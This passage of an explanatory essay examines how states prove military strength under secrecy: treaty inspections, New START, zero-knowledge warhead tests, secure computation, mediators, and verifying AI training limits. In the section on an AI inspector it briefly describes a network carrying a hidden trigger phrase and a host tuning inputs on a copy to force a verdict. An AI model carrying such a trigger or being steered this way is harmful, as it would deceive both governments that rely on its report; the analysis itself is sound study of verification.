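| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: several treaties | Warships and combat aircraft: treaties with restricted inspections or none |
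| Military use is hard to recognise | Production of uranium and plutonium: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons: no treaties |

An enrichment plant can make fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside to check. States can usually tolerate this, because inspectors learn little about their armies there. Inspecting spacecraft can reveal more about a state's forces. Spacecraft can also serve both peaceful and military purposes, since one that can dock with a satellite to repair it could also destroy it. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could find no good way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. The United States would have needed to open its spacecraft to inspection, which could have revealed how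 it used satellites to guide its forces and spy on Soviet ones.

AI seems to have many uses and no obvious military form. The same chips and much of the same software can serve a hospital or choose missile targets. States may find it easier to limit what AI systems do than which systems they own, but they could then respond to a violation only after it caused harm.

### Counting rules and sample inspections

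The most familiar way to prove strength is to declare it and let the rival check a sample. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, worked this way. According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, the treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, which made the count simpler but less accurate. The two governments regularly exchanged data and could inspect each other's bases at short notice. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads while covers hid their shape.

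Random sampling is more likely to detect large violations than small ones. Suppose B declares 100 missiles and has hidden extra warheads on ten of them. Inspectors who check ten missiles at random have a 67 percent chance of finding at least one violation. If B has cheated on only one missile, the chance is 10 percent. A count also does not show whether the missiles would work.

Declaring weapons can reveal their locations, which would help an attacker. Cryptography could reduce this risk. State B could give state A a list of its weapons' locations, with each entry locked by a separate code. A couldn't read an entry until B unlocked it, and B couldn't change any entry after handing over the list. A could then pick one entry, B would unlock only that one, and inspectors would check whether the weapon was there. If a satellite spotted a launcher, A could also ask B to unlock the matching entry,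 to check that B hadn't left the launcher off the list. No arms treaty has yet used such a list.

Even the older kind of inspection has stopped. PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* reports that inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly wanted Russia defeated in Ukraine. This fits the trade-off, since knowledge of a nuclear base is more useful to a state that may soon want to attack it. Russia also stopped exchanging data, and the United States then did the same.

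New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) criticises President Trump for rejecting Putin's offer to keep the treaty's main limits while the two countries worked on a new agreement. On 19 November 2026, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits (Liang, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Trump was open to inspections in all three countries as part of possible cuts (*Трамп не исключил инспекций ядерных арсеналов в США, России и Китае*, 2026). As of December 2026, the three governments had not begun to negotiate.

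The end of the limits fits poorly with Coe and Vaynman's theory. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US government judged that Russia had not gone far above the limits after 2023, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. The US government reached this judgement without inspectors, so it could apparently check the limits fairly well, yet there was no deal. One likely reason is that Washington also wanted to limit China's growing arsenal.

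The Federation of American Scientists thinks inspectors are unlikely to return soon and describes a substitute called Cooperative Technical Means, in which states would agree to let national or commercial satellites count their missile launchers and bombers. AI could make the counting much easier by searching the images. A state with mobile missiles would still worry about revealing their locations, but it could display them at an agreed hour and then move them.

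### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

A detailed picture could show inspectors whether an object is a real nuclear warhead, but it would also reveal the design. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on machines that would measure the contents of a sealed container and show only a pass or a fail. Each side had to worry that the other would tamper with the electronics, because the host could hide a switch that turned every result into a pass and the inspectors could hide a device that recorded the secret measurements.

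In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to check that a warhead is genuine without ever recording its design. Inspectors fire neutrons through a warhead they already trust and through the object they are testing, and detectors on the far side count the neutrons that come out. For example, if 600 neutrons would reach one detector through a real warhead, the host secretly starts that detector at 400 so that it finishes at 1,000. The host sets every other detector to reach the same total. If the object is genuine, the inspectors see 1,000 on every detector and learn nothing about the object's shape.

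If the object is a fake that lets through only 450 neutrons at that point, the detector finishes at 850. The host could cheat by starting the detector at 550. But the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the trusted warhead. If they put the set that starts at 550 there, the detector finishes at 1,150 and reveals the cheating. A cheating host has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection in one test but only about a 3 percent chance in five.

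A zero-knowledge warhead test proves that two objects match while revealing almost nothing about either. But inspectors first need a warhead they trust is real, perhaps one taken from a missile they chose themselves. The test also can't show how many warheads a state has hidden elsewhere. Researchers have tried the method on metal blocks, but no treaty has used it.

### Computing a joint answer from secret inputs

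Cryptographers can also let two parties calculate an answer together while each keeps its own data secret. In principle, A and B could enter detailed facts about their forces and receive only A's chance of winning, which would be nearly ideal for bargaining. Suppose the program rates A's strength at 60 and B's at 40, and reports that A has a 60 percent chance of winning. Since A knows its own strength, it can work out B's. But it doesn't learn whether B's strength comes from aircraft or missiles, or where those weapons are.

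However, the calculation doesn't check whether the inputs are true. A weak B can enter 90 as easily as 40, so this method proves nothing about strength unless someone else has verified the data. The two sides would also need to agree on a formula for turning forces into odds, and military analysts have no formula they can show to be reliable.

Danish sugar beet farmers used secure multiparty computation in 2008 to find a market price for their production contracts without revealing individual bids. A bid committed a farmer to trade at that price, so he could lose money by making a false one. States would not have the same reason to be truthful, because a false claim of strength doesn't commit them to anything.

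### A mediator who hears both sides

A mediator can use secret information without proving it. In the earlier example of secret arming, each state arms 40 percent of the time and two armed states always fight, so the risk of war is 16 percent.

Suppose the two states announce openly whether they are armed. An armed state then gets 0.6 from an unarmed one, and two unarmed states split the prize equally. An unarmed state will be tempted to say it is armed unless two states that both say so still fight five times in six. The risk of war therefore falls only to about 13 percent.

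Now suppose each state privately tells a mediator whether it is armed. When only one is armed, she proposes giving it 0.6 of the prize three times in four and an equal split otherwise. When both are armed, she proposes an equal split three times in eight. An armed state that is offered half therefore faces even odds that its rival is armed. At those odds, fighting is worth exactly half the prize, so it accepts. An unarmed state now gains less by pretending to be armed, so two armed states need to fight only five times in eight to deter bluffing. The risk of war falls to 10 percent, if the states don't change how often they arm.

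In *Mediation and Peace* (2015), Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani prove that in a model like this one, a mediator who can only make recommendations does as well as an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement. The mediator must be willing to let some armed states fight, because otherwise states could bluff safely.

States have often used mediators, but not ones who follow a plan like this. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested the idea in a laboratory experiment. Participants told the truth to a mediator more often than to each other, but they were no more likely to reach a peaceful settlement than without one, even when the mediator was a computer carrying out the best plan. Small amounts of dishonesty cancelled the benefit. An AI mediator might be more discreet than a person, but small lies would cause the same problem.

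### An AI inspector that reports only a verdict

More ambitiously, an AI system could examine B's forces in detail, report one conclusion to both governments, and then erase everything it had seen. If B trusted the system to erase the data, B could show it war plans that no human inspector would ever be allowed to see. The conclusion would become common knowledge if both governments received it together.

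B won't admit a system that A's engineers built, because it might smuggle out secrets, and A won't believe one that B's engineers built. Building it jointly helps only if each side can find anything the other has hidden. With simpler equipment, the host can supply two identical machines, and the inspectors can use one and take the other apart. Taking apart a large neural network is less informative, because engineers can read every number in it and still be unable to rule out a hidden rule, such as reporting that B is strong whenever a certain phrase appears in a file.

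B could also deceive an honest system by preparing false records, or by practising on a copy until it found inputs that produced the verdict it wanted. If B had no copy, it could not practise this way, but it also could not check the system for spyware. The system would therefore need evidence that B did not control, such as satellite images or measurements from A's own sensors.

One yes-or-no answer about a state's strength reveals little about its forces, but 20 well-chosen ones can distinguish more than a million possibilities. So the two sides would have to agree on the questions in advance and limit their number.

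A neutral country or international agency could run the system, as Coe and Vaynman suggest for human monitors. They warn that states may doubt a third party's impartiality or fear that a rival has infiltrated it, as the CIA did in Iraq. No rival states are known to have used such an AI inspector. It seems most plausible for narrow factual questions, such as whether a factory makes a banned missile. A forecast of who would win a war is harder to trust because its accuracy is hard to measure.

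### Disclosure with conditions attached

Suppose state B is strong but can prove this to state A only by revealing details of its forces that would raise A's chance of winning a war from 0.3 to 0.55. Each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. After seeing the proof, A would accept no less than 0.45 of the prize, which leaves B at most 0.55. B can expect 0.6 (0.7 minus 0.1) if it keeps its secret and fights, so it chooses not to prove its strength.

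Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton study a possible solution in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). Their agents can make binding promises that depend on each other's promises, as two computer programs could if each could read the other's code. B's program could be written to reveal whether B is strong or weak only if A's program was certain to take 0.35 from a strong B and 0.65 from a weak one, whatever else it learned. If both types are equally likely, A gets 0.5 on average, compared with 0.45 from the risky demand in the basic example. A strong B gets 0.65 instead of 0.6, and a weak B gets 0.35 instead of 0.3, so everyone gains and there is no war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, such agents can do as well without a mediator as they could if they had no secrets.

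States are not yet agents of this kind. A government has no code that a rival can read, and its successor can break its promises. Nor can a government prove that it has forgotten what it saw. Two governments could let AI negotiators exchange the secrets, but each negotiator would have to prove that it controlled its country's army and that nobody was copying the data. Until such proof is possible, one state's promise not to use another's secrets is no more credible than any other promise in a commitment problem.

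### Verifying limits on AI

Governments may want the same kind of proof about AI itself. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare any AI training run above a certain size before it began. Chips would produce cryptographically protected records of how much computing they had done, without revealing the model or the training method. A joint office would compare these records with lists of chips and request access to a site when something looked wrong.

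This would show that declared chips had done roughly what their owner claimed. The records could still reveal when a new model was likely to appear and how efficiently a rival used its chips. They would not cover undeclared chips, so the other side would also have to search for hidden data centres, which are easier to find than hidden software because of their size and power supply. A data centre also can't be moved, so declaring its location usually gives an attacker less new information than declaring the location of a mobile missile.

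Daley argues that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse. Better analysis of the records would catch more violations, but it would also let a rival infer more secrets. If a state responded by releasing less, opponents of the agreement at home would have reason to demand more inspections because of the remaining doubt. The argument is plausible, but the protected chip records would still help if they reduced what a rival learned by more than they reduced the chance of catching a violation.

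No technical method can decide how much doubt a government should accept. Daley gives the example of the early 1963 negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union over a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two countries discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, and both numbers were political judgements. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

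The imagined agreement also depends on both countries preferring an early warning to a surprise. Daley acknowledges that a country expecting its lead in AI to become decisive would have little reason to join. Better verification will not persuade such a country to sign.

If governments do become interested, they will need methods that already work. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, recommends doing the technical work now, even though a political opportunity seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. Such work can take many years, as it did for the warhead tests. Unlike a test for warheads, a method for verifying AI may also need redesigning each time the chips and training methods change.
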